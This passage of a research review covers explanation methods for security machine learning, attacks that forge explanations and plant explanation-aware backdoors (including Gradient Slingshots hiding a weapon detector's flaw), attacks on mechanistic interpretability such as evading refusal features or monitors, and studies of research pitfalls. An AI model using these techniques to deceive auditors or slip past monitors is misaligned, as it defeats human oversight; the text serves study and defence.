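where y is the score. This can mislead when a feature has already had its full effect. Suppose the score rises with a feature until the feature reaches 1, then stays flat. If the feature's value is 2, the gradient is 0, although the feature produced the whole score. Integrated Gradients corrects this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline, such as an input of zeros, and multiplying by the distance. Here the average is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the relevance is 1, the feature's full contribution.

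Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score and passes it backwards through the network. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and received 2 from one unit and 1 from another, those units get 4 and 2. The total relevance stays the same in every layer.

LIME explains a network's decision without access to its weights. It makes several hundred copies of the input, sets random features in each to zero, and records the network's output for each copy. It then fits a linear model to these outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original, and uses the linear model's coefficients as the explanation.

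### Which methods suit security systems

Most explanation methods came from image recognition. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, tested six of them on security tasks. Besides the four above, they included SHAP and LEMNA, which also learn from altered copies of the input. They rebuilt four systems:

| System | Task | Input | Accuracy |
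|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | Detect Android malware | Drebin's features | 98.0% |
| Mimicus+ | Detect malicious PDF files | 135 properties of the document | 99.4% |
| DAMD | Detect Android malware | The app's raw instructions, up to about 520,000 | 94.9% |
| VulDeePecker | Find flaws in C and C++ code | Snippets of 50 words and symbols | 90.8% |

The Braunschweig team proposed six criteria for judging explanations. The first, descriptive accuracy, measures how fast the model's score drops when someone removes the features that the explanation ranks highest. The second is sparsity, because an analyst can't examine thousands of features. For one malicious app, LRP marked 14 instructions as clearly relevant and LEMNA marked 2,048. The other four criteria are completeness (a usable result for every input), stability (the same result in every run), efficiency, and robustness against attackers.

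These are averages over the four systems. The accuracy column gives the area under the curve of the falling score, so lower is better.

| Method | Needs the weights | Descriptive accuracy | Same top features in another run | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | 0.43 | 100% | 0.3 s |
| LRP | Yes | 0.45 | 100% | 0.05 s |
| Gradients | Yes | 0.60 | 100% | 0.005 s |
| LIME | No | 0.58 | 35% | 0.2 s |
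| LEMNA | No | 0.70 | 29% | 180 s |
| SHAP | No | 0.82 | 28% | 4.8 s |

Integrated Gradients and LRP did best overall. The methods that rely on altered copies had a further problem, because they need some copies to switch class. Removing random features often makes malware look harmless, but it rarely makes a harmless app look like malware. As a result, more than 65 percent of the apps in the Drebin+ data could get an empty or meaningless explanation.

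If the model's weights are secret, Warnecke and colleagues recommend either using LIME or training a substitute model on the system's outputs and explaining the substitute. On Drebin+, about 70 percent of the top ten features for the substitute matched those for the original network. *SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics* (2022) also found Integrated Gradients and similar methods effective in three security applications, but reported that the results were hard to use in practice.

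### Explaining a software flaw

The methods disagreed most on VulDeePecker, where each produced a different top ten. In one example, a program reserves space for 50 characters and then copies 100 into it. Integrated Gradients highlighted `wmemset`, which fills the source text. LIME highlighted `memmove`, which does the faulty copying, and marked `wmemset` as evidence against a flaw. An explanation should show what the network used, which may not be the actual mistake, so LIME's answer isn't necessarily better even though a programmer would prefer it. The two methods had almost the same descriptive accuracy on this system (0.57), so their averages don't show which one better reflects what the network used here.

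Even an accurate explanation of VulDeePecker's decisions gave a programmer little help. The system replaces names and numbers with placeholders, which removes the information that one buffer size is 50 and the other 100. It also cuts off code that a person would need. Many of the highlighted symbols were semicolons, brackets and equals signs, which suggested that the network had memorised quirks of its training data.

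Rieck's group returned to the problem in its 2021 paper "Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Discovery", which deals with networks that process code as a graph. The group's "Hunting for Truth" (2023) analyses explanation methods using directed fuzzing, according to Machine Learning and Security's *News and Updates*. Directed fuzzing steers generated inputs towards chosen places in a program, so it can test the code that an explanation points to.

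### Changing the input

Warnecke and colleagues judged from published attacks that none of the six methods met the robustness criterion. One of these attacks came from another group at TU Berlin. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed that an attacker can alter a picture almost invisibly so that the network's answer stays the same but the explanation becomes any image the attacker chooses, in one case the sentence "this explanation was manipulated".

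The attacker needs the network's weights and looks for an altered picture x′ that minimises

‖h(x′) − t‖² + γ · ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

Here h is the explanation, t is the target explanation, g is the network's output, and γ sets the balance between the two aims. Each explanation is itself a gradient or something similar, so the attacker needs the gradient of a gradient. Networks often use the function max(0, x), whose slope is constant on either side of zero, so this second gradient vanishes. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore replaced it with a smooth curve while computing the attack:

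softplus(x) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βx))

With a large β, the curve is almost the same as the original function. They then tested the altered pictures on the unmodified network.

They tried this on six explanation methods, including Integrated Gradients and LRP, with 100 pairs of ImageNet photographs for each. In each pair, they altered one photograph so that its explanation would match the other's. The resulting explanations closely resembled the targets, and the network classified every altered photograph as before. Three other networks gave comparable results.

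All inputs with the same score form a surface, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. An attacker who moves an input along this surface keeps the score the same, but the gradient turns as the surface curves. A step of 0.01 turns the perpendicular by about 0.6 degrees on a circle with a radius of 1, but by 57 degrees on a circle with a radius of 0.01. Where the surface curves sharply, a tiny change to the input can therefore produce a completely different explanation.

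For smooth networks, Dombrowski and colleagues proved a limit on the change between two points p and q on the surface:

‖h(p) − h(q)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, q) ≤ β · C · d(p, q)

In this formula, h is the gradient scaled to length 1, λ is the strongest curvature nearby, d is the distance along the surface, and C depends on the weights. The function max(0, x) has a kink at zero, which corresponds to an infinite β, so the formula no longer sets a limit.

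Based on the formula, the defender computes the explanation on a copy of the network that uses softplus with a β of about 1, but still uses the original network for predictions. This restored the original explanations for all six methods and needs only one forward and one backward pass. SmoothGrad, which averages the explanations of noisy copies, worked about as well but typically needs 10 to 50 passes. Attacks designed for the smoothed methods were much less successful but remain possible. The proof covers only gradient explanations, and the explanation describes a slightly different network from the one that made the decision.

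Malware is again harder to attack than photographs, because an attacker can't change its features slightly and has to keep the program working. Warnecke and colleagues concluded that such attacks seem possible but need further research.

### Changing the model

An attacker who controls the model can mislead an analyst about many inputs at once. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) gives a theoretical reason: real data fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs, and a model's behaviour outside that part can change without affecting its predictions on real data. For example, if two features always have the same value in real data, a model that uses only the first and a model that uses only the second will agree on all real data, but their gradients will point to different features. A company could use this to hide that its model depends on a person's sex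 or skin colour.

Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, added a trigger. Wressnegger was also a co-author of the Braunschweig comparison. The attacker takes a finished network and continues training it with two goals, correct labels and chosen explanations:

L = (1 − λ) · (prediction error) + λ · (distance from the chosen explanation)

For clean images, the chosen explanation is the original network's. For images with the trigger, the attacker has three options:

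- Fooling changes only the explanation.
- A red herring changes the prediction and draws attention to something irrelevant.
- Full disguise changes the prediction but keeps the explanation that the clean image would have had.

The researchers used CIFAR-10 images and a network with 91.9 percent accuracy. In the simplest test, the trigger was a 4-by-4-pixel square covering 1.6 percent of the image. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed. With the red herring, the network assigned 99.6 to 100 percent of triggered images the attacker's label, "automobile".

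The manipulated explanations matched some targets more closely than others. The mean squared error was about 0.03 when the target was a plain square, but exceeded 1 when it was the opposite of the original explanation. A plain square would make an analyst suspicious, so the team also tried a blurry, meaningless pattern, intended to make the analyst blame the explanation method and set the image aside.

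The final version, *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors* (2023), defeats SentiNet and Februus, two defences that use explanations to find backdoor triggers. It also includes an attack on an Android malware classifier. Full disguise would be pointless in this case, because the explanation of a supposedly harmless app would still list its malicious features, so the attack uses a red herring that highlights harmless features.

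Keeping a model's weights secret does not prevent its explanations from being manipulated. *Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations* (Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) extended model manipulation to explanation methods that use only inputs and outputs. An earlier attack by Slack and colleagues on LIME and SHAP exploited the unnatural look of the altered copies of an input that these methods use. A manipulated system can recognise these copies and pass them to a harmless model, while a biased model handles the real cases.

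*Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024) proposes defending against explanation-aware backdoors using batch normalisation, a step in which a network rescales its internal values with averages recorded during training.

### Faking the picture of an internal unit

Some methods explain a part of the network instead of a single decision. Feature visualization starts from random noise and follows the gradient to an image that makes a chosen unit respond as strongly as possible. If the result looks like a rifle, an auditor concludes that the unit detects rifles.

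Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, showed how to choose that image. Rieck, Warnecke and Lukas Pirch of the Berlin group were among the authors. The search begins near a predictable starting point and passes through images that look nothing like photographs. The attacker retrains the network on this route only, so that the gradient at every point q leads to a target image t:

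gradient at q = γ · (t − q)

Each step then covers a fixed share of the remaining distance. At 10 percent per step, about half a percent of the distance is left after 50 steps. A second training goal keeps the network's responses to real images unchanged. The proof assumes a plain search, but the attack also worked on common variants that shift or rotate the image between steps.

In ResNet-50, the team replaced the picture for the "wolf spider" unit with a Dalmatian holding a tennis ball. The new picture showed the dog's eyes and fur and the green of the ball, but not the whole scene. Accuracy fell from 76.1 to 75.1 percent. Larger networks were easier to manipulate. Among 16 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the narrowest lost 30 to 51 percentage points of accuracy and the widest lost 2 to 5.

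In a case study, the researchers trained a weapon detector with wrong labels so that it classified every assault rifle as harmless. The visualization of the rifle feature would normally have exposed this, but after the attack it showed a penguin. The detector still recognised 98 percent of other weapons, compared with 99.3 percent before the attack.

Bareeva and colleagues suggest checking which real photographs activate the feature most. For the rifle feature, about 91 of the top 100 photographs were the same before and after the attack, and none showed a penguin. For the spider unit, about 72 were the same, but the top photograph now showed a Dalmatian. This check defeats the attack as published, but it needs suitable test images. Nanfack and colleagues had already shown that the ranking of real photographs can be manipulated, so an adaptive attacker might do that too.

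### Who can rely on an explanation

Researchers disagree about what follows from these attacks. In *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments*, Noppel and Wressnegger doubt that current explanation methods can reveal attacks on a model, because attackers can forge the explanations. They found few defences and noticed that researchers use "robust" for different properties, some of which may conflict. Warnecke and colleagues acknowledge the attacks but still want explanations to be a standard part of learning-based security systems. They point out that an attacker needs access to parts of the system, and that explanations help developers find flaws in their training data.

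The two positions mostly concern different situations. A developer debugging their own model on trusted data faces none of these attackers, and the evidence favours using Integrated Gradients or LRP in that case. If the same developer examines a suspicious file, the file's author may have manipulated the explanation, but would need to know a lot about the model. An auditor who receives a model from its vendor is in a much weaker position, because the vendor can manipulate both the model and its explanations. A customer who sees only a company's answers is in an even weaker one. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), a survey, cites experiments in which detecting manipulation took an impractically large number of queries.

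Developers can also make explanations misleading without meaning to. Some train a model to produce sensible explanations, for instance by penalising it when the explanation highlights the background of a photograph. Noppel and Wressnegger observe that this closely resembles the training used in an attack. The model may learn to ignore the background, or it may only learn to produce explanations that don't highlight it.

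### Attacks on mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, often relies on a sparse autoencoder. This second network splits the model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The features can vary even without an attacker. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites a paper titled "Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features".

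*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes how attackers could also use the findings of interpretability research. If researchers publish how a model refuses dangerous requests, someone with access to the model can look for requests that don't activate that mechanism. If a monitor watches for known features, an attacker can search for inputs that avoid them. The review advises researchers to work with developers on a fix before publishing such details about a model in use, but it doesn't consider the risk a reason to restrict interpretability research.

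AMIRA, the Berlin project on deceiving this kind of analysis, starts in 2027 and has no results yet. Gradient Slingshots is an early example of what it will study. In the weapon-detector scenario, the auditor splits the model's activity into features, interprets each feature from its picture, and traces the decision back to the features. The attack falsifies only the pictures, so the auditor can do everything else correctly and still conclude that the detector classifies an image as harmless because it contains a penguin.

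## Which research mistakes inflate reported results?

Explanation methods can also reveal flaws that no attacker planted. When Warnecke and colleagues explained the decisions of VulDeePecker, a network that detects vulnerabilities in code, many of the highlighted symbols were brackets and semicolons. A network that relies on punctuation can still do well in a test if the training and test data share the same patterns, but it may fail on other code.

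In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022) described ten pitfalls, which are flaws in a study's design or evaluation that make its results misleading. They looked for these pitfalls in 30 published papers and ran experiments to measure their effect. Five of the eight authors were current or former members of Rieck's group. The other three worked in London and had helped write *TESSERACT*, the study of how malware detectors age. *Dos and Don'ts* won a Distinguished Paper Award at the USENIX Security Symposium, according to BIFOLD's *Cybersecurity under scrutiny* (2022).

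### Ten pitfalls, from data to deployment

The pitfalls follow the order in which researchers build a system.

| Stage | Pitfall | What goes wrong | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Sampling bias | The data do not represent the problem in practice | Harmless apps come from one store and malware from another | Avoid mixing incompatible sources, analyse each separately, and state the limits |
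| Collecting data | Label inaccuracy | Labels are wrong or change over time | Antivirus scanners disagree about an app | Check some labels by hand, clean the training labels, or wait until labels settle |
| Designing and training | Data snooping | Training uses information that would not be available in practice | A malware detector learns from apps newer than the ones it has to judge | Set the test data aside early and respect the order in time |
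| Designing and training | Spurious correlation | The model learns a pattern that has nothing to do with the task | Most recorded attacks come from one network, so the model learns its addresses | Use explanation methods to check what the model has learned |
| Designing and training | Biased parameter selection | The final settings depend on the test data | Researchers pick the alarm threshold that works best on the test set | Choose settings on a separate validation set |
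| Evaluating | Inappropriate baseline | The study lacks a comparison with suitable other methods | A neural network competes only against similar networks | Include simple models and methods without machine learning |
| Evaluating | Inappropriate measures | The reported figures hide what matters in use | A study reports only accuracy although attacks are rare | Choose measures that reflect daily operation |
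| Evaluating | Base-rate fallacy | People misread good figures because they ignore how rare attacks are | A false-positive rate of 1 percent sounds low | Report precision and recall, and relate false alarms to the number of harmless events |
| Deploying | Lab-only evaluation | The study neither tests realistic conditions nor discusses practical limits | A system that guesses which website someone is visiting chooses from a short, fixed list | Approximate real conditions, including changes over time and limits on computing power |
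| Deploying | Inappropriate threat model | The study ignores attacks on the model itself | A malware detector never faces malware designed to evade it | Test against an adaptive attacker, with full knowledge of the model if possible |

Data snooping takes the most forms, and Arp and colleagues divide it into three groups. One of these, test snooping, means using the test set before the final evaluation, which researchers often do by accident. For example, some methods for text and code weight each word by how many files contain it. If researchers calculate these weights from all files before setting the test files aside, information about the test files leaks into training.

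Temporal snooping occurs when an experiment ignores the order of the data in time, for example by splitting old and new apps randomly between the training and test sets. Well-known datasets cause a subtler form of snooping, because researchers who have read earlier papers about the data may choose a method that suits the test set without ever having looked at it.

Selective snooping means cleaning the data with knowledge that a deployed system wouldn't have. Suppose a researcher discards every app that only a few antivirus scanners flag, because its label is uncertain. The remaining malware is already recognised by scanners, so the test becomes too easy. Keeping only the apps that an analysis tool can process has a similar effect.

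Wrong labels are easier to repair than most of the other problems. Arp and colleagues reversed 9.7 percent of the labels in Drebin's training data and applied an existing cleaning method, which found 84 percent of the reversed labels and wrongly flagged only 0.2 percent of the correct ones. They also report that cleaning restored most of the lost detection performance, but the printed results contain an error. For the correctly labelled data, the paper gives an F1 score of 0.955, which should lie between the precision of 0.900 and the recall of 0.928.

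### Rare attacks and false alarms

With 100 harmless events for every attack, a detector that catches 99 percent of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1 percent raises about 100 false alarms for every 99 hits, so its precision is only about 50 percent. In general,

precision = t / (t + n · f)

where t is the detection rate, f is the false-positive rate, and n is the number of harmless events per attack. The same detector gives very different results as n changes:

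| Harmless events per attack | False alarms for every 99 hits | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99% |
| 9 | 9 | 92% |
| 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1% |

The first row describes a laboratory test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless events. If there are 100 harmless events for each attack, the false-positive rate has to fall to about 0.11 percent for nine out of ten alarms to be real.

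Two of the pitfalls, inappropriate measures and the base-rate fallacy, concern this problem. A study with inappropriate measures leaves out figures that readers need. In the base-rate fallacy, the figures may be correct, but someone draws the wrong conclusion from them. ROC curves make this fallacy easy to commit because they plot the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold, and neither rate depends on how common attacks are. The detector above would therefore have an excellent curve in every row of the table. A curve that plots precision against recall would show the difference between the rows.

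Precision can mislead too if the test data contain too many attacks. For that case, Arp and colleagues recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of attacks and harmless events that the detector classifies correctly, FP is the number of false alarms, and FN is the number of missed attacks. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0. The coefficient is only a partial remedy because it also depends on how common attacks are. For the detector above, it is 0.98 with equal numbers of attacks and harmless events, and 0.70 with 100 harmless events per attack. Researchers who can't collect data with realistic proportions can still calculate the expected precision at a realistic value of n.

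### Thirty papers under review

To find out how common the pitfalls are, Arp and colleagues looked through ten years of papers from the four leading security conferences and chose 30 that made prominent use of machine learning. Six were about malware detection, and four each were about intrusion detection, finding software vulnerabilities and website fingerprinting (guessing from encrypted traffic which site someone is visiting). The rest covered seven other topics. The 30 included the team's own earlier papers on Drebin and *TESSERACT*.

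Two reviewers from a pool of six assessed each paper, and a third helped to settle disagreements. If they were still unsure, they chose the milder rating. Before they settled any disputes, their agreement was 0.832 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is agreement no better than chance, and values above 0.8 count as reliable.

Every paper had at least three pitfalls. The table shows the share of papers in which each pitfall was fully present, meaning it affected the experiments throughout and the researchers had done nothing to correct it.

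| Pitfall | Fully present |
|---|---|
| Sampling bias | 60% |
| Data snooping | 57% |
| Lab-only evaluation | 47% |
| Inappropriate measures | 33% |
| Spurious correlation | 20% |
| Inappropriate baseline | 20% |
| Inappropriate threat model | 17% |
| Label inaccuracy | 10% |
| Biased parameter selection | 10% |
| Base-rate fallacy | 10% |

Sampling bias was at least partly present in 90 percent of the papers, data snooping in 73 percent, and lab-only evaluation, inappropriate measures and inappropriate threat models in more than half each. The papers discussed only 22 percent of these problems. The reviewers sometimes could not judge whether a pitfall was present, for example because a paper did not explain how its researchers had chosen the settings or divided the data. Such omissions also make a study harder to repeat.

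The team then contacted 135 authors of the reviewed papers. Forty-nine replied, covering 13 of the 30 papers. Of these, 48 agreed that the study helps to raise awareness, and all 49 accepted that their own paper might have at least one of the pitfalls. On average they saw 2.77 pitfalls in their own work, while the reviewers had found at least three in every paper.

The surveyed authors considered lab-only evaluation the most widespread problem, with 92 percent agreeing that it is frequent in security papers. Seventy-seven percent said the same of the base-rate fallacy, although the reviewers had found it fully present in only three papers. Most respondents thought that inappropriate measures and biased parameter selection are easy to avoid (62 percent each). They were less sure about data snooping, where 44 percent neither agreed nor disagreed.

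### Four experiments

A common pitfall may do little harm, so Arp and colleagues rebuilt well-known systems in four areas and measured how much the results depended on flaws in the data or the comparison.

The first experiment was about Android malware. Companies rarely release their data, as BIFOLD explains, so researchers merge apps from several sources. Many use AndroZoo, which then held more than 11 million apps. About 80 percent of the apps in a random sample come from Google Play, but about 70 percent of the apps that at least ten scanners flag come from Chinese stores. A researcher who ignores this will end up with harmless apps mostly from Google Play and malicious ones mostly from Chinese stores.

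The team combined 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play first with 1,000 malicious apps from two Chinese stores, then with 1,000 from Google Play. They tested Drebin's features and those of Opseqs, which uses sequences of an app's instructions.

| Measure | Drebin, two sources | Drebin, Google Play only | Opseqs, two sources | Opseqs, Google Play only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.4% | 98.0% | 97.2% | 94.8% |
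| Precision | 96.8% | 93.0% | 82.2% | 71.3% |
| Recall | 96.4% | 84.6% | 88.3% | 73.4% |

With Drebin's features, the classifier missed about 36 of every 1,000 malicious apps in the mixed collection and 154 when all apps came from one store. Accuracy hardly changed, so reporting only accuracy would have hidden the problem. The address play.google.com was among the five features that counted most towards classifying an app as harmless, which suggests that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the store.

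Malware from Google Play may be harder to detect because it has already passed Google's checks, but this probably doesn't explain the drop entirely. Chinese malware was easy to detect only when the harmless apps came from somewhere else. When the team took both harmless and malicious apps from a single Chinese store, recall was just 80 percent for one store and 76 percent for the other.

The second experiment used VulDeePecker again. Its dataset has 39,757 pieces of code, 26 percent of which are labeled "vulnerable". Arp and colleagues noticed that some buffer sizes (the amount of memory that a program reserves) occurred almost only in harmless code. For example, of 116 buffers with room for 32 characters, 115 were in harmless pieces. VulDeePecker can't have used the sizes themselves, because it replaces numbers with placeholders, but these placeholders were still among the symbols that most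 influenced its decisions.

The comparison with simpler methods is stronger evidence. The team trained a linear support vector machine that only checks which short sequences of symbols occur, and used a program called AutoSklearn to choose and combine standard models. The detection rates are for a false-positive rate of 2.9 percent.

| Model | Adjustable numbers in the model | Vulnerable code detected |
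|---|---|---|
| VulDeePecker | 1,200,000 | 81.8% |
| Linear model | 66,000 | 96.3% |
| AutoSklearn | 850,000 | 89.4% |

VulDeePecker is a recurrent network, a type designed to follow the order of symbols across a whole piece of code. A linear model that ignores most of this order did better, so the more complex design had no visible benefit on this dataset. The linear model may rely on the same quirks, so its better result doesn't prove that it has learned to recognize vulnerabilities.

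The third experiment, on code authorship, used the same Google Code Jam files as the forgeries by Quiring and colleagues. Contestants work under time pressure, so many paste a personal template into every file, including functions they don't use for the task. When the team removed unused code from the test files, the accuracy of both attribution methods fell by 48 percent. When they also removed it from the training files and retrained the classifiers, accuracy was only 6 and 7 percent lower than at the start. The classifiers had relied heavily on the templates because these were the easiest clue, but after retraining they could still recognise most of the programmers without them.

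The fourth experiment examined Kitsune, which looks for attacks in network traffic. It calculates 115 features for every packet and passes them to 12 small neural networks, whose outputs go to another network that decides whether the packet is unusual. The test data cover 119 minutes of traffic from three computers and nine smart devices, during which the dataset's creators simulated a Mirai malware infection.

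Arp and colleagues compared Kitsune with a textbook rule for finding outliers, the boxplot method. They counted the packets in each ten-second window and computed two limits from harmless traffic:

lower limit = Q₁ − 1.5 · (Q₃ − Q₁) and upper limit = Q₃ + 1.5 · (Q₃ − Q₁)

A quarter of the windows have fewer packets than Q₁, and a quarter have more than Q₃. If Q₁ is 100 and Q₃ is 140, the limits are 40 and 200, and the rule flags every packet in a window whose count is outside that range.

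| Detector | Attack packets detected at 0.1% false positives | Detected with no false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 88.2% | 87.3% |
| Boxplot rule | 99.6% | 99.6% |

The rule works so well because the simulated attack is conspicuous. The number of packets jumps after 74 minutes, and harmless traffic seems to stop at the same moment. A real attack would probably make up a tiny share of the traffic, so this result doesn't show that counting packets is enough to stop Mirai. It also doesn't show that Kitsune can't detect other attacks. But a test that such a simple rule can pass doesn't justify using 13 neural networks, especially in a system meant for small devices with little computing power.

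### How far the evidence goes

The experiments cover six of the ten pitfalls, leaving out data snooping, biased parameter selection, the base-rate fallacy and weak threat models. Earlier work such as *TESSERACT* had already measured the effect of snooping across time. The systems tested came from areas in which the team had published. Arp and colleagues acknowledge that this selection is biased but consider it acceptable, because the experiments only need to show that pitfalls can distort results. That is reasonable, but it means the experiments can't be used to estimate how much a typical security paper overstates its results.

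The same limit applies to the 30 reviewed papers, which the team chose as representative examples rather than at random. The team admits that the choice is "not entirely free from bias". Even in a random sample of this size, a result of 90 percent would be compatible with a true share between about 74 and 97 percent. The percentages therefore describe these 30 papers better than they describe the field. Still, the papers come from the most selective conferences and many are highly cited, so less prominent work is unlikely to have far fewer of these mistakes.

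Because the pitfall categories overlap, a study with "at least three pitfalls" may contain fewer than three separate mistakes. The paper describes biased parameter selection as a special case of data snooping, and sampling bias as a common cause of spurious correlations. In the Android experiment, a single decision about where to get the malware produced both sampling bias and spurious correlations.

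The six reviewers agreed closely, with an alpha of 0.832, but they met regularly and twice revised the definitions, reassessing the finished reviews each time. The alpha means that they applied their shared criteria consistently, but other experts might choose different criteria. The surveyed authors agreed with the findings only 63 percent of the time on average. Some may have been defending their work, while others may have known about undocumented precautions that the reviewers missed because they considered only the paper, its appendices, and its code and data. The survey received no answers about 17 of the 30 papers.

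Arp and colleagues accept that researchers can't always prevent sampling bias, label inaccuracy or lab-only evaluation. There is no complete register of malware from which to draw a fair sample, for example, and testing an attack on real users may be unethical. They also accept that some remedies are still open research problems, but say that awareness is the first step. In a later magazine article, *Taking the Red Pill* (2023), they advise researchers to "do your best" and to state openly which problems remain. By that standard, it is more serious that papers discussed only 22 percent of their pitfalls than that 90 percent of papers had some sampling bias, because researchers may have no way to get better data but can always describe the limits of the data they used.

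The team calls its study the first to explore such pitfalls systematically across computer security. Sommer and Paxson had covered several of the same problems for intrusion detection in 2010. Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues proposed a checklist for the whole field in *Machine Learning (In) Security* in October 2020, the same month the first version of the ten pitfalls appeared. The study was new mainly in combining a catalogue of pitfalls with a count of how often they occur and with experiments.

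### Has practice improved?

The ten pitfalls have become a standard reference. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a guide for researchers, lists them and recommends studying the paper before designing an experiment, as a better use of a week than further tuning. In 2024, *Communications of the ACM* published a shorter version of the paper, *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security*. It uses the same 30 papers and figures, so it doesn't show whether research practice has changed.

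Battista Biggio, co-author of *Wild Patterns*, wrote the introduction to that version. In *Machine Learning in Computer Security Is Difficult to Fix* (2024), he argues that security data become obsolete unusually fast because the monitored systems change and attackers keep trying to get past the defences. This makes it hard, perhaps impossible, to collect large amounts of representative data. He wants more tools that automate the design and debugging of models.

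Progress is clearest in Android malware detection. According to *Breaking Out from the Tesseract* by Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), researchers have adopted the rules for testing on newer apps and with a realistic share of malware. For example, the dataset for *LAMD* (2025), a detector based on a language model, keeps apps in chronological order, preserves the real-world share of malware and includes apps from different stores. But the change is incomplete. *Don't Trust Us*, a 2026 paper on privacy in malware detection, also splits its apps by time, but 43 percent of its training apps and a similar share of its test apps are malicious. *TESSERACT* had estimated a realistic share at about 10 percent.

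Following recommended practices does not guarantee consistent results. In *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025), Chow, Arp and others compared two datasets, APIGraph and Transcendent, that both follow the advice from *TESSERACT* and the ten pitfalls. They tested five detectors on apps from 2014 to 2018 in both datasets, and all five consistently scored higher on APIGraph.

The team traced the gap to choices that earlier guidelines had left open. One such choice is how many antivirus scanners must flag an app before it counts as malware. APIGraph required 15 and Transcendent required 4, and a high threshold may leave mainly malware that is easy to detect. When Chow and colleagues rebuilt APIGraph with a threshold of 2, the best detector's average score over time fell from 0.84 to 0.77, and to 0.68 in the last 18 months. Changing the threshold had no clear effect on Transcendent.

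Researchers can also date an app by the day someone built it, published it, or first uploaded it to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many scanners. The upload dates were a poor substitute for publication dates on Google Play. Their similarity by month was between 0.13 and 0.23, where 1 means that the two sets of dates match. *LAMD* uses upload dates, so even a carefully built dataset can put apps in the wrong order.

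The share of malware in a dataset still has a large effect on scores for newer apps. On data from 2021 to 2023, Drebin's average score over time was 0.59 when 42 percent of the apps were malicious and 0.43 when 10 percent were.

Chow and colleagues also examined 527 papers and found 42 Android datasets. Forty of these violated at least three of their five new recommendations. This is weak evidence that researchers ignored the earlier advice, because most of the recommendations did not exist when they built the datasets. But over half of the datasets mixed apps from different sources, which the 2022 paper had warned against.

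Similar problems appear in security research that uses deep reinforcement learning. In this method, a neural network learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest reward, for example when defending a simulated company network. In *SoK: The Pitfalls of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 in much the same way as the 2022 study. They defined 11 pitfalls specific to this method and found at least two in every paper and 5.8 on average. More than half of the papers, for instance, did not fully specify what the system could observe, what it could do or how it earned rewards. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) applies the approach to research with language models. Neither study can show whether the original ten pitfalls have become rarer, because their lists of pitfalls and the kinds of papers they cover differ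 from those in the 2022 study.

Repeating the 2022 review every few years would answer that question, but it takes many hours of expert work. In *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs*, Heye, Kindermann and colleagues (2026) tried to automate the review. They had a small language model read each paper twice, once with a prompt describing a pitfall as present and once with a prompt describing it as absent. They used the difference between the model's internal states as a direction representing the pitfall. They then measured how far the model's internal state for a new paper lay in that direction and passed the results for all pitfalls to a classifier.

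Heye and colleagues report an accuracy of 90 to 100 percent for seven pitfalls, using the verdicts on the original 30 papers. For biased parameter selection, the method did about as well as guessing, probably because most papers give too little information for a verdict. Ten papers were reserved for finding the directions, which left at most 20 for testing, so the high figures are preliminary. They could not test the method on sampling bias or data snooping because it needs at least five papers with a pitfall and five without it, and too few of the 30 papers were free of these two.

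## Do the mistakes recur with language models?

The study of ten research pitfalls appeared before language models became common in security research. In *Chasing Shadows*, published in December 2025, Jonathan Evertz, Niklas Risse and 13 colleagues similarly reviewed research that depends on large language models. They worked at CISPA, at the Max Planck institute and the university in Bochum, and in Karlsruhe, Vienna and elsewhere. Three of them, Arp, Quiring and Wressnegger, also worked on the earlier study.

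In pre-training, developers train a language model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. They or others may then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller dataset for one task. Users steer the finished model with a written instruction called a prompt. Mistakes can occur at every step. The table shows in how many of the 72 papers each pitfall was fully, partly or probably present.

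| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers affected | Papers that discuss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Researchers train on web data without checking for planted content | 20 | 0 |
| Inaccurate labels | A language model labels the data or judges the results, and nobody checks its answers | 15 | 9 |
| Data leakage | The model has already seen test data, or other information it would not have in practice | 47 | 10 |
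| Model collapse | Training on the output of language models makes a model's own output less varied and more faulty | At least 10 | 0 |
| Spurious correlation | The model relies on patterns unrelated to the task | 22 | 2 |
| Context truncation | The input is too long for the model, so part of it gets cut off | 24 | 10 |
| Prompt sensitivity | The study uses one fixed or vague prompt, although small changes in wording can change the result | 23 | 5 |
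| Surrogate fallacy | Researchers draw conclusions about models they did not test | 34 | 5 |
| Model ambiguity | The paper does not identify the exact version of the model | 62 | 0 |

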